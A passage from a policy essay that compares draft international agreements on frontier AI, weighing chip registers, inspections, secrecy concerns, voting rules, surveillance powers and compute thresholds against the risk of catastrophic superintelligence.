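Belfield replies that governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce evidence of how serious the threat is. Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add restrictions as leaders became more worried. They also argue against waiting, because there are more chips in more places every year, and because governments that come to see AI as decisive may start building secret data centres.

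The argument about waiting is good, but it supports a chip register better than a ban, because nobody in 2030 will be able to reconstruct where every chip went in 2027. Registering only new chips wouldn't be enough, since a hidden stock of old ones can still train a dangerous model. The sceptics are mostly right about the politics for now. A government may want to know about a rival's training runs even if it doesn't believe that AI could cause human extinction, but it also has to think that this knowledge is worth revealing its own runs.

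### Secrecy and advantage to rivals

Many governments would refuse inspections because inspectors could learn their developers' methods. This risk is large under the MIRI agreement, which requires a developer to show inspectors all its training code and data and to give them saved copies of the model on request. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan risks leaks and would give up America's lead in AI. They estimate that lead at around six months, the time it might take a Chinese company to catch up if the United States paused alone.

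An opponent could answer that six months might decide who builds the most powerful systems, and that only countries that comply would lose that time. Supporters think the lead is worth little if superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it. Whether the trade is sensible therefore depends on how likely one thinks that outcome is. In a 2023 survey that supporters cite, 38% of researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

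The Agency could avoid most of this dispute. It would not require anyone to pause, so the United States would keep its lead, and it would not need code or training data. But a government that regards even how many chips it has as a military secret will not join.

### Sovereignty and the concentration of power

The two drafts take opposite approaches to sovereignty. Under the ISIA's majority rule, countries with no frontier developers could order inspections in the countries that have them, which the United States Senate would be very unlikely to accept. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China keep their vetoes, and all other countries follow rules that those two set. The double majority suggested earlier, with separate votes for host countries and the rest, would be easier to defend than either. It would work better for setting thresholds than for ordering inspections, because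 host countries could vote to block inspections of one another.

Critics also fear the body's own powers, which a government could easily turn against its opponents. The ISIA could ban research, and its inspectors could monitor the employment and whereabouts of scientists who once worked in restricted fields. The MIRI agreement drops the word "whereabouts", but it would allow features that let the council switch chips off remotely.

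Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They would limit abuse by sharing control among several countries, defining each power narrowly and making its use more transparent. This is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the agreement would create a large surveillance system to prevent something that was not imminent.

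Scher and colleagues defend the research ban as a way to keep the Agency from having to monitor ever smaller clusters. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink from 16 H100 chips to less than one in about two and a half years, and the Agency's inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

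The Agency would have no such power. At the same rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the lowest threshold suggested earlier for the Agency's permitted range. The largest runs would still exceed the threshold and would probably still produce the most capable models.
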